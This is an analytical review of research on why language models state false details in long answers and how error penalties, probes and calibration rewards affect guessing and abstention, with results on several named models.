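Most people who ask for a biography want more than five facts and would probably accept one mistake in fifty. A target for each claim therefore suits long answers better than a target for the whole answer, but someone then has to divide every answer into claims and check them all.

The odds improve if the model can tell which claims are doubtful and leave them out. Suppose that 40 of the 50 claims are each 99.9% likely to be true and the other 10 are each 90% likely. The average is still 98%, and the whole text has about a one-third chance of being true. Without the 10 doubtful claims, that chance rises to 96%. But identifying those 10 is the problem of discrimination again, repeated dozens of times in one answer.

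### How a false detail gets into the text

A biography usually opens with the person's name and occupation, which are easy to write, and goes on to a date and place of birth, an education, a career and some honours. A model that has learned this form tends to supply each in turn. Once it has written "born on" or "his awards include", it has to continue with a date or an award. It could have avoided the topic a few words earlier, but now the sentence has no natural ending without the fact, even if the model doesn't know it.

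Writing a long answer is quite unlike responding to a question that a model can answer or decline. In the open models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the first word of a reply nearly always settled whether the model would answer or decline, but the first word of a biography doesn't settle whether the model will guess a date in the fourth sentence. The model also has no obvious way to decline a single detail, since biographers rarely list the things they don't know.

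Models sometimes add false details that the form doesn't require. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) examines a model's account of a court case that includes the phrase "at his residence in San Diego". The model invented the place, and the account would have read well without it.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote two biographies of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge, the first in about 100 words and the second in about 200. In the shorter version, he became chief justice of the high court of Andhra Pradesh in February 2010. In the longer one, he was promoted in 2009, a date the researchers marked as false. The model always chose its most likely next token, so random sampling did not cause the difference.

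Zhao and colleagues offer this as an example of a model running out of reliable facts. It doesn't fit that description well, because the same model had given the correct date in the shorter text. It isn't much like a bluff either, since a model gains nothing by giving a wrong date when it can produce the right one. It looks more like the failures of recall that Ruscio and Thompson produced by changing the format of a question.

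### What happens as answers get longer

Researchers measure the accuracy of long answers by splitting them into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checking every one. The usual score is factual precision:

factual precision = supported facts / all facts in the answer

FActScore, a widely used method from 2023, compares each fact with a Wikipedia page, so it can reject true statements that the page doesn't mention. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the fact that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because Flaherty's page doesn't include it. SAFE, from 2024, searches Google instead, and VeriScore, from the same year, checks only verifiable claims. Zhao and colleagues combined FActScore and SAFE by using Google only for facts that Wikipedia did not support. On 786 facts from biographies, their method agreed with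 the majority of three human checkers 89% of the time, compared with 84% for SAFE and 70% for FActScore.

They used this method to measure how precision varies with the requested length alone. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people, and its precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These drops are small compared with the 11% of facts on which the method and the human checkers disagreed. The method's errors would largely cancel out if they were the same at every length. However, longer answers may contain more true but obscure facts that a search fails to confirm.

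Most long texts contain errors even when precision is high. In one of the experiments, the biographies each contained about 60 facts after the first sentence, and about 91% of these were supported, which leaves five or six unsupported facts per biography. Under the rule that one falsehood makes the whole text a hallucination, nearly every biography would probably count as one.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the fall in precision, all on biographies:

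- Early errors cause later ones. The researchers changed a fact in the first sentence, for instance by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had the model continue. Precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and over all the later sentences it rose slightly.
- The length of the preceding text makes the model less accurate. They asked for a section on the person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on the career. Precision in the career section stayed at about 92% whether the first section had 100 words or 400.
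- The model runs out of reliable facts. They compared texts of 400 words on one topic with texts that gave 200 words to each of two topics. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic per text and 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% and 85.4%.

They conclude that the third explanation, which they call facts exhaustion, is the main one. The first test is weaker than it looks, because little in an actor's career depends on his exact date of birth. The snowballing that Zhang and colleagues found began with wrong answers that the model then had to justify, such as on whether a number is prime. Zhao and colleagues also found that an unsupported fact made the next one slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the effect didn't extend to later facts.

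The figures for length also suggest modifying their conclusion. If a 200-word biography contained the facts of the 100-word one and as many again, about 90% of the added facts would have support (2 × 92.2 − 94.5). The same calculation gives about 89% for the facts added between 200 and 500 words. Precision by position also drops early and then changes little, from 97% in the first sentence to 92% in the second and 91% over all the sentences after the first. If the model were steadily running out of facts, precision should keep falling. The opening of a biography seems to contain unusually well-documented facts, and most other details seem about equally likely to be wrong until the user asks for more on a subject than the model has learned.

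Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) examines models that describe images. The researchers cropped the images to about a third of their area or supplied two sentences of description and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier, which fits facts exhaustion, since the model had less left to describe truthfully. But *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that hallucinations gather towards the end of summaries of long documents, where the model is given the facts and so can't have run out of remembered ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that false answers tend to be longer, so much so that length alone often detects them as well as more elaborate methods do. This correlation doesn't show that length causes the errors, because a model might write more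 when it lacks the answer.

None of these results shows that the model has low confidence in the details it adds. Zhao and colleagues describe facts exhaustion as a model moving on to details it is less confident about, which would fit the guessing explanation well. But they measured whether the details were true, not how confident the model was, and they acknowledge that they could not examine its knowledge directly.

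### Detecting an invented detail as the model writes it

Obeso and colleagues come closer to measuring doubt. They had models answer thousands of prompts that call for long factual answers, some of them from a set called LongFact. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to check the names, dates, places and references in each answer. The researchers used the results to train probes that predict, from a model's activations at each token, whether that token belongs to an invented detail. Some were linear probes, and others added small trainable adapters to the network.

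The table compares the probes with two measures of uncertainty in the model's output: semantic entropy, and next-token entropy, which is high when the model gives similar probabilities to many possible continuations. The values are AUROCs for short trivia answers and for LongFact answers:

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B, short | Llama 3.1 8B, long | Llama 3.3 70B, short | Llama 3.3 70B, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
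| Next-token entropy | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Linear probe | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Both measures of output uncertainty work much less well in long answers. One likely reason is that a biography can continue in many true ways. A model may assign similar probabilities to mentioning a person's school and her first job, which raises the entropy even though it can state both correctly. In a trivia answer, the uncertainty is usually about the answer itself. A model that left out details with high output uncertainty would therefore drop many true ones along with the false ones.

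The probes show that the activations contain better information, but that information may not be about the model's own doubt. A probe trained on one model detected invented details in another model's text almost as well as in its own model's, usually with an AUROC 0.02 to 0.04 lower. It may be picking up something that any model with broad knowledge could detect in the finished text, such as a name that doesn't fit with the rest. Obeso and colleagues also labeled a detail as invented if the search found too little information to confirm it, so the probes may partly detect obscurity. A human checker agreed with the labels in 84% of 50 cases.

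The signal also comes late, when the model has already written most of the sentence. In a phrase such as "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong, and Obeso and colleagues designed the training so that one suspicious token could flag the whole phrase. A system could delete the phrase and try again, but they tested only a simpler remedy, on short questions, where the system replaced the answer with an abstention. To reduce hallucination meaningfully in that test, they had to give up about half of the right answers.

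### Leaving out doubtful details

Kalai and colleagues can reply to the objection that a long answer gives a model no point at which to decline, because leaving out a doubtful detail is a form of abstention. They list it among the ways to signal uncertainty, along with hedging and asking questions, and add that binary grading gives no credit to answers that omit dubious details. If graders reward detail, a model learns to include details it should have left out, just as it learns to guess at birthdays.

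How well this works depends on what the grader counts. Take a biography with 55 true details and 5 false ones, and suppose that a model could leave out doubtful details about as well as the best probe of Llama 3.3 70B detects them in LongFact answers. That probe catches 72% of invented details if one accepts false alarms on 10% of the true ones. The model would then drop 3.6 false details and 5.5 true ones on average, with these scores:

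| Scoring rule | All 60 details | Doubtful details left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for each true detail, no penalty | 55 | 49.5 |
| Target 0.75 for each detail | 40 | 45.3 |
| Target 0.9 for each detail | 10 | 36.9 |
| 1 point if the whole text is true | 0 | about 0.19 |

Only the first rule, binary grading of each detail, favours the longer text, because a false detail and a missing one both earn nothing. Binary grading of the whole text favours the shorter one, because each doubtful detail makes the text more likely to fail. The definition of error that Kalai and colleagues adopt for biographies would therefore discourage false details if graders used it, unless the user had asked for the detail.

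The trade is also much better than it was for short questions. The model gives up a tenth of its true details and removes almost three quarters of the false ones, partly because the signal is fairly good and partly because most of the details were true to begin with. (The example borrows the number of details from GPT-4o's biographies and the detector from a Llama model, so it is only an illustration.)

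Real graders seem closer to the first rule than to the others. Kalai and colleagues expect WildBench to mark an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with hallucinations, but they inferred this from the marking instructions and did not test it. Another part of those instructions matters more for long answers, because it lists "missing key information" alongside factual errors and hallucinations as an example of a flaw in replies that get 5 or 6 out of 10. An answer that omits an important date can therefore get the same mark as one that invents it, and will get a lower mark if the grader doesn't notice the invention.

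Other tests explicitly require long answers. IFEval, which measures how well models follow instructions, includes a request for a summary of at least 300 words, and the grader checks whether the model followed the instructions. A model with only enough facts for 100 words has to fill the rest with something else. The LongFact prompts that Obeso and colleagues used end with a request to "provide as many specific details and examples as possible". Zhao and colleagues also cite research from 2023 in which language models acting as judges favoured longer answers, and Kalai and colleagues note that such judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

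Models can leave out details when asked to be brief. According to *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), two instruction-tuned models hallucinated in 83.6% and 72.8% of their answers to the usual LongFact prompts. When they were asked for answers of about 256 tokens, the rates fell to 12.3% and 14.8%. If every claim had the same independent chance of being false, the original answers would have to be 8 to 14 times as long as the short ones to explain the drop, so the models probably also changed which facts they included. A base model that did not follow the length instruction hallucinated in 92.9% of answers without it and 90.4% with it.

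This result supports the reply, because it suggests that a demand for detail causes many of the false details. But it doesn't show that the models shortened their answers by leaving out low-confidence details. The best-known facts about a person usually come first in a biography, so a model could become more accurate just by stopping early.

The obvious remedy is to penalise false claims in long answers during reinforcement learning, but how much detail the model keeps depends on the reward. A model rewarded for precision alone could score 100% with one safe sentence. If it lost points for false claims and gained none for true ones, it would do best to write nothing. The reward therefore has to give points for true details too, and a confidence target for each detail does this. At a target of 0.75, the model in the example above would score higher by leaving out its doubtful details, although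 this would also remove a tenth of the true ones.

Giving the whole answer a single reward creates a further difficulty. In the common training method that Li and Ng describe, every token of an attempt shares the same advantage. If a biography with 49 true claims and 1 false one scores better than the other attempts, training makes the false claim more likely along with the true ones, even if the false claim lowered the score. Over many attempts, the penalty should still make details that are usually false less likely, but when a detail appears in only a few biographies, training has few examples to average over. Li and Ng's remedy for reasoning chains, which scores each sentence separately, would avoid much of this problem in long answers too, but it requires checking every sentence.

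### Confabulation as a better word

Some researchers prefer to call these errors confabulations. In neurology, confabulation means producing false memories without intending to deceive. A patient with severe memory loss who has spent a week in hospital may say, when asked about yesterday, that he went to the office. He has filled a gap in his memory with something typical of his life, and he believes it. Kalai and colleagues use the word once, for invented acronyms. Farquhar and colleagues use it in a narrower sense, for false answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

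"Confabulation" describes the false details in long answers better than "guessing" does in at least one respect. A guess is an answer to a question, and nobody asked where the man in the court case lived. The model added a detail of the kind that such accounts usually contain, and nothing suggests that it weighed the chance of being right against the value of including it. "Confabulation" also doesn't imply bluffing, since a patient who confabulates is not hiding any doubt.

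"Guessing" and "confabulation" lead to different expectations about what would help. A student who guesses will leave more blanks if wrong answers lose points. A patient who confabulates doesn't doubt his answer, so a warning about mistakes should do little unless something first makes him notice the gap in his memory. For a language model, that would mean supplying the facts or strengthening the connection between its internal signals and its words. Obeso and colleagues observed something consistent with this when they trained adapters to detect inventions. With few constraints on how the model's behaviour could change, some models became more likely to acknowledge uncertainty in their answers, although the training did not reward it. The researchers describe the observation as anecdotal and did not measure the size of the effect.

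Confabulation also needs no incentive, so it should appear in base models, which have had no post-training. The base model in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* did hallucinate in more than 90% of its long answers. But Kalai and colleagues expect this too, since their account of pretraining doesn't depend on rewards for guessing either. The two explanations make different predictions about assistants. If false details are confabulations, changing how graders treat detail should mainly change how much a model writes. It should also make the model drop doubtful details first if they are guesses.

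The comparison with patients has its own weaknesses. The patient believes his story, whereas GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about them in a new conversation. Calling the error "confabulation" also does not explain how training produces it or estimate how often it should occur. The guessing explanation at least identifies a cause that developers can change. That cause is plausible for details that a grader counts, such as a list of awards in a biography, but much less plausible for an address that no grader would have noticed was missing.

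## What happens when wrong answers are penalised

If models hallucinate because guessing is advantageous, they should guess less when it no longer is. An experimenter can test the decision claim by stating a penalty for errors in the prompt. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any change in its behaviour must come from how it responds to the stated penalty. A developer can test the training claim by building a penalty for errors into the rewards used in training.

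### Three possible results

Take a model that answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its confidence divides the questions into two halves, with 40 right and 10 wrong in the confident half, and 20 right and 30 wrong in the doubtful half. The table shows what might happen once errors lose points:

| Result | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, 1 point lost per error | Score, 3 points lost per error |
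|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | −60 |
| Declines half the questions at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 | −30 |
| Declines the doubtful half | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Sorts better, then declines the doubtful half | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 42 |

A model that declines to answer the half of the questions it is least sure of makes far fewer errors, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before, with an AUROC that stays at 0.71. The penalty has changed only how confident the model must be before it answers, as the training claim predicts. Yona and colleagues call this sliding along the existing trade-off curve, and complain that many supposed cures for hallucination do only this.

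In the last row, the model declines just as often but withholds 12 right answers instead of 20, and the AUROC is 0.88. A penalty with this effect would have made the model more cautious and also improved its choice of which answers to withhold. Either the model already had a signal of uncertainty that it was not using, or training gave it a better one. A penalty that changed nothing would count against the guessing explanation, at least for the model and questions in the test.

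The row for random refusals is a useful check. When one point is deducted for each error, a model that gets more answers right than wrong always lowers its score by declining at random, because its surplus of right answers shrinks in proportion to the share of questions it declines. A rise in the score therefore means that the model did something more selective than declining at random.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

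The experiment that Kalai and colleagues added to the *Nature* article put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four of the strongest models available in February 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The instructions for the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so it is unclear which version answered. GPT-4.1 graded each reply as correct, incorrect or no answer.

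The models answered each question first without the scoring rule, then with it at confidence targets of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The prompts expressed the rule as a reward for abstaining. At a target of 0.5, for example, an abstention earned half as much as a right answer and an error earned nothing. This has the same break-even point as a one-point penalty for errors, and in a small check the two wordings gave similar results.

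Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple filter against hallucination. The model answers twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it replies "I don't know". They wanted to see whether stating the scoring rule would make developers more willing to adopt such a filter, but the experiment also shows how models respond to stakes.

The next table gives the results for the question alone, as percentages, without and with the filter. The article reports scores, but one can calculate the error rate from them, because a one-point penalty lowers a model's score by exactly its error rate.

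| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The filter lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who competed on accuracy would leave it out. For GPT-5, that would mean accepting 30 more errors per hundred questions to get 7 more right answers. This is good evidence for the part of the training claim about developers, because a working remedy can make a model look worse on a leaderboard.

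The filter also removed fewer right answers than Yona and colleagues' simulation would suggest. It removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors and 14% of its right answers, whereas the simulated model would lose about a third of its right answers for a similar reduction in errors. But the filter needs a second reply for comparison, which a model writing a single reply doesn't have.

To see what the stakes themselves do, one can compare the score on the bare question with the score when the prompt states the rule. The following scores are points per hundred questions, with one point lost per error:

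| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule not stated, with filter | Rule stated, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule changed only a few words of the prompt, but it raised all four scores by between 3 and 20 points. Each model already had more right answers than wrong ones, so random refusals would have lowered its score. The effect is clearest in Grok 4, which got 49% right when the prompt told it to guess. If it got no more than 49% right under the penalty, its errors must have fallen from 47% to 27% or less.

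This result is the best evidence so far for the decision claim in leading models. With the same weights, the models gave fewer wrong answers relative to right ones when errors carried a larger penalty, so they seem to have had some usable signal of uncertainty that they did not use when given only the question. Kalai and colleagues report that the models also abstained more as the stated target rose, "in all cases but one". A model that only became more cautious at any mention of scoring would not show this pattern, but the tested models could still be responding to how strict the instruction sounded, without comparing any probabilities.

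Stating the rule helped Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as the filter did. GPT-5 gained 13 points from the stated rule and 23 from the filter. Its repeated answers therefore contain information about its errors that it does not fully use when deciding whether to give a single answer.

### How closely models follow a stated target

At targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models had negative scores without the filter, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at 0.75 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the prompt made answering worthwhile only above that level. Gemini 3 Pro needed the smallest improvement to break even at 0.75, since about 72% of its answers to the bare questions were right, but it still did not become selective enough.

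Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence, meaning that the models applied the target but overestimated their chances of being right. The models may instead have estimated their chances reasonably but applied the target badly, since they had to turn a phrase about credit for abstaining into a threshold for their own behaviour. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Either way, the models adjust to the stakes much more crudely than a test-taker who weighs each answer against the penalty.

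The article's main conclusion is that the filter never lowers the score when the prompt states the scoring rule, even if wrong answers carry no penalty. With no penalty, Gemini's accuracy rose from 71% to 73%. But Kalai and colleagues changed the filter for this case. Because the prompt told the models always to answer, the system picked the better of two answers and never abstained. The original filter would probably have lowered accuracy again. The result shows that a system can do well under several scoring rules if it can adapt to each one, but withholding right answers still lowers the score on a test of accuracy.

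Smaller models may respond less to the stakes of a wrong answer. Simhi and colleagues tested small base models and found that prompts demanding accuracy did not reduce their errors. Those models had no post-training to teach them to decline, so they would probably respond less than a commercial assistant does.

### Cautious and bold models compared

Different developers, and even the same developer at different times, release models that decline at very different rates. Kalai and colleagues use the two OpenAI models introduced earlier, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, to illustrate this. The *Nature* article calls the newer one GPT-5-mini and reports a fresh test of both, with and without an instruction to guess. The table gives percentages of SimpleQA questions:

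| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published results | o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| *Nature*, question alone | o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| *Nature*, prompt says to guess | o4-mini | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

Similar accuracy with very different error rates suggests that the models differ in when they answer rather than in their knowledge. Suppose two models can reliably answer the same 20 questions out of 100. If one guesses at the remaining 80 and the other declines them, both get about 20 right, but the first makes nearly 80 errors and the second makes none. A difference in knowledge would change the number of right answers. The inference is uncertain, however, because a model that often declines may be declining some questions it could have answered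 correctly.

When both models were told to guess and had to answer almost everything, their accuracy differed by less than two percentage points and their error rates by less than three. Their error rates differed by 56 points when they were given only the questions. Nearly all of that difference therefore came from their willingness to answer rather than their knowledge.

GPT-5-mini was much more likely to decline questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred, getting about 6 right and 56 wrong. Only 9% of these extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. Without the instruction, it therefore withheld about 73% of the wrong answers and 27% of the right answers it gave when told to guess. Predicting whether an answer would be right only from whether the model answered or declined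 gives an AUROC of about 0.73. These estimates assume that the instruction did not change its other answers.

So the model has some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but that ability is limited, in the range that Yona and colleagues describe. Of the answers it gave to the bare questions, 57% were still wrong. If each error were penalised by one point, the model would have scored higher by declining all of those questions. Greater caution could remove more errors, but unless the model gets better at sorting its remaining answers, it will lose many of the right ones too.

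Kalai and colleagues say that accuracy-based evaluation keeps language models "always in exam mode". That fits o4-mini, whose behaviour hardly changed when it was prompted to guess, but not GPT-5-mini, which declined most of the questions until it was prompted to guess. However, the instruction was to make its best guess if unsure, so GPT-5-mini could simply comply without comparing the value of a guess with the value of a refusal. The intermediate targets are a harder test, but the article gives no results for GPT-5-mini on them.

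An error rate alone is a poor measure of a model's caution, as the four larger models show. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers to similar shares of the bare questions, 28% and 30%, but Gemini got 71% right and declined almost none, while Claude got 37% right and declined a third. A better measure is how often a model answered wrongly, instead of declining, among the questions it didn't get right. Calculated from the article's scores, that rate is about 97% for Gemini, 92% for Grok 4, 86% for GPT-5 and 48% for Claude.

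Claude's caution also lowered its accuracy, which rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess. It had therefore been declining a fair number of questions it could have answered correctly. The other three models gained at most one percentage point, because they had rarely declined to answer.

OpenAI adds in its summary that a model need not be large to recognise its limits. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline questions in that language, whereas one with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answers are to be right. GPT-5-mini's results are compatible with this, since it had modest knowledge of SimpleQA's subjects but declined most of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

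These comparisons show that answering policy can vary separately from knowledge, which the training claim requires, but they don't show why the models differ. OpenAI did not release two versions of GPT-5-mini that differed only in the penalty for errors, and a developer can make a model more cautious by other means, such as adding refusals to the examples the model learns to imitate. Showing that rewards set the policy requires an experiment that changes the rewards.

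### How a penalty acts during training

Take again the eight attempts at one hard problem, with one right answer, six wrong ones and one "I don't know". A penalty of one point per error changes each attempt's advantage over the group as follows:

| Attempt | Binary reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (one attempt) | 1 | +2.6 | 1 | +2.3 |
| "I don't know" (one attempt) | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.9 |
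| Wrong (six attempts) | 0 | −0.4 | −1 | −0.5 |

With the penalty, training makes the abstention more likely instead of less, because "I don't know" now scores above the group's average. Training still reinforces the right answer most, even if the model reached it by luck. If the group had contained seven errors, one abstention and no right answer, binary grading would have given the model nothing to learn from, while the penalty would have strongly favoured abstaining.

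But the penalty does nothing if none of the attempts is an abstention. The group then contains only two reward values, and subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whether an error earns 0 or −1. A model that never says "I don't know" would therefore learn the same thing as it would under binary grading. A developer using this method has to get the model to abstain occasionally before a penalty can make abstention more common. If penalising errors failed to change a model, the reason might be that it never abstained during training, not that it lacked a guessing strategy.

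Shi and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by rewarding "I don't know" on unsolvable problems, and three of their four models came to decline far more often. The experiment showed that rewards can change how often a model declines, but not whether they can also improve its judgement of its own answers to solvable problems.

### Rewarding a model for stating its doubts

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this with a reward that depends on confidence. The model reasons about a question, answers, considers how uncertain it is, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

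reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is a standard way to grade forecasts. A right answer given with complete confidence earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses 1 point. A wrong answer given with 30% confidence loses only 0.09.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. Under binary grading, it scores 0.3 points on average, whatever confidence the model states. Under the new reward, it scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average if the model states 100% confidence, and 0.09 if the model states 30%. In general, an answer with probability p of being right scores highest on average when the model states p as its confidence, and the average reward is then p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

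Not every way of scoring confidence has both properties. The logarithmic score, also common in forecasting, rewards honest probabilities too, but adding it to the reward for correctness can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, would earn about −0.31 on average, whereas an answer sure to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the squared score avoids this problem.

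This reward still favours guessing. If the model accurately reports the chance that its answer is right, an answer with a 10% chance scores 0.01 points on average, while one certain to be wrong scores 0. The reward therefore trains a model to indicate that it is guessing rather than to stop guessing. It is closer to Yona and colleagues' proposal of honest hedging than to the error penalties of Kalai and colleagues.

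The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and in equal shares of the data these included both of the relevant ones, one of them, or neither. One copy of the model received the binary reward and another the calibration reward. The researchers then tested both on new questions of this kind and on six other sets, which covered trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, common sense and science:

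| Measure | Base model | Binary reward | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, training task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Wrong answers, training task | 60.3% | 37.0% | 37.9% |
| AUROC, training task | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, training task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Right answers, other tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| AUROC, other tasks | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Calibration error, other tasks | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

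Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, with the answers grouped into ten bands of confidence. In the table, any answer that isn't right counts as wrong. On the training task, "right" meant an exact match with the answer key.

The binary reward left the model with no useful stated confidence. Its AUROC is at chance, and its calibration error equals its error rate on the training task, as it would if the model gave 100% confidence for every answer. The guessing explanation predicts this, but the base model was already badly overconfident, and the researchers asked for a confidence only in testing, not during the binary training. The result shows that rewarding right answers did nothing to correct the overconfidence, but it is weaker evidence that the reward taught the model not to express uncertainty.

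With the calibration reward, the model's stated confidence went from useless to moderately informative about which of its answers were right, with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison nearly isolates the effect of the reward, because both copies started from the same base model and trained on the same questions. However, the copy trained with the calibration reward also learned to write an analysis of its uncertainty, which may have helped regardless of the reward.

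It is less clear whether the training created new information. The stated confidence of the copy with the binary reward distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, but the average probability of the tokens in its answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on the training task, slightly better than the 0.69 for the confidence that the other copy learned to state. The copy trained only for right answers therefore still held information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect. On the other tasks, token probability reached only 0.60, compared with 0.68 for the trained confidence, so the new reward seems to have added information there.

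The improvement on other tasks is also evidence that the model learned more than a simple trick. On the training questions, it could have learned to check whether the paragraphs contained the answer, and to state low confidence if they did not. That would not help with trivia or school mathematics, where no relevant paragraph is missing. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model learned more general habits because it had to keep adjusting its stated confidence as its ability changed during training. A separate copy of the model, trained afterwards to predict which answers were right, did about as well on the training task but reached only 0.58 on the others.

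Yona and colleagues raise a difficulty with teaching doubt by example. If a developer writes "I don't know" beside a fact that the model knows, the model learns to feign ignorance, and such labels soon go out of date if the model learns new facts during training. A reward that grades each answer as the model gives it addresses this difficulty because it has no fixed labels. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model might learn a rule such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. The results for the six other sets are averaged over quite different subjects, so they can't exclude such a rule for obscure facts.

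In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on 15,000 mathematics problems. The calibration error on mathematics was 0.26 with the binary reward and 0.10 with the calibration reward. A version first trained to imitate 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis had the best calibration, but it lost a good deal of accuracy on other subjects, possibly because this training erased some of what it had learned earlier.

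None of this reduced the share of wrong answers, which was 37% or 38% on the training task under both rewards. Whether it reduced hallucination depends on how hallucination is defined. A false answer with a stated confidence of 20% is hardly presented as true. But Kalai and colleagues argue in the *Nature* article that calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination, because a model that gave only false answers, each with 0% confidence, would have no calibration error. They add that it may often be better to withhold such answers, especially from users who ignore warnings of low confidence. A developer could do this by setting a threshold on the stated confidence, but with an AUROC of 0.69 this would also withhold many right answers.

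### Training models to confess

Yona and colleagues argue that some errors would persist under any reward. They cite the confession experiment mentioned earlier (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025). They say the models learned to confess to deliberate safety violations but not to hallucinations, because a model can't report an error that it does not represent internally.

That inference fits honest mistakes, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, but the result doesn't require it to hold for hallucination in general. Confessing to misconduct requires different information from confessing to a factual error. When a model breaks a rule, the conversation usually contains a record of what it did, so it can confess by comparing that record with the rule. To confess that a date is false, it needs some knowledge of the fact itself, because a false date looks just like a true one.

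A model may also doubt an answer without believing it is false. If it is 60% confident in an answer, it can honestly say no when asked "Was that false?", because the answer is probably right. Over 100 such answers, it would confess to nothing and leave about 40 errors unreported, even though it had judged its uncertainty accurately each time. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no would reveal this doubt.

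Even if a skill fails to transfer, a model may still be able to learn it directly. Damani and colleagues' model got better at indicating which of its answers were wrong when its reward depended on doing so, including on subjects outside its training. Yona and colleagues themselves cite research in which reasoning models hallucinate more but express their confidence better. They also accept that better probes might find signals of truth that current methods miss, though they doubt that any such signal covers the whole range of obscure facts.

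One could test Yona and colleagues' explanation by rewarding a model for confessing factual errors, then training a probe on its activations to detect those errors. If the probe found many errors that the model did not confess, the model would have represented them, and the problem would be in how it reports them. If the probe and the confessions missed the same errors, the explanation would look much stronger.
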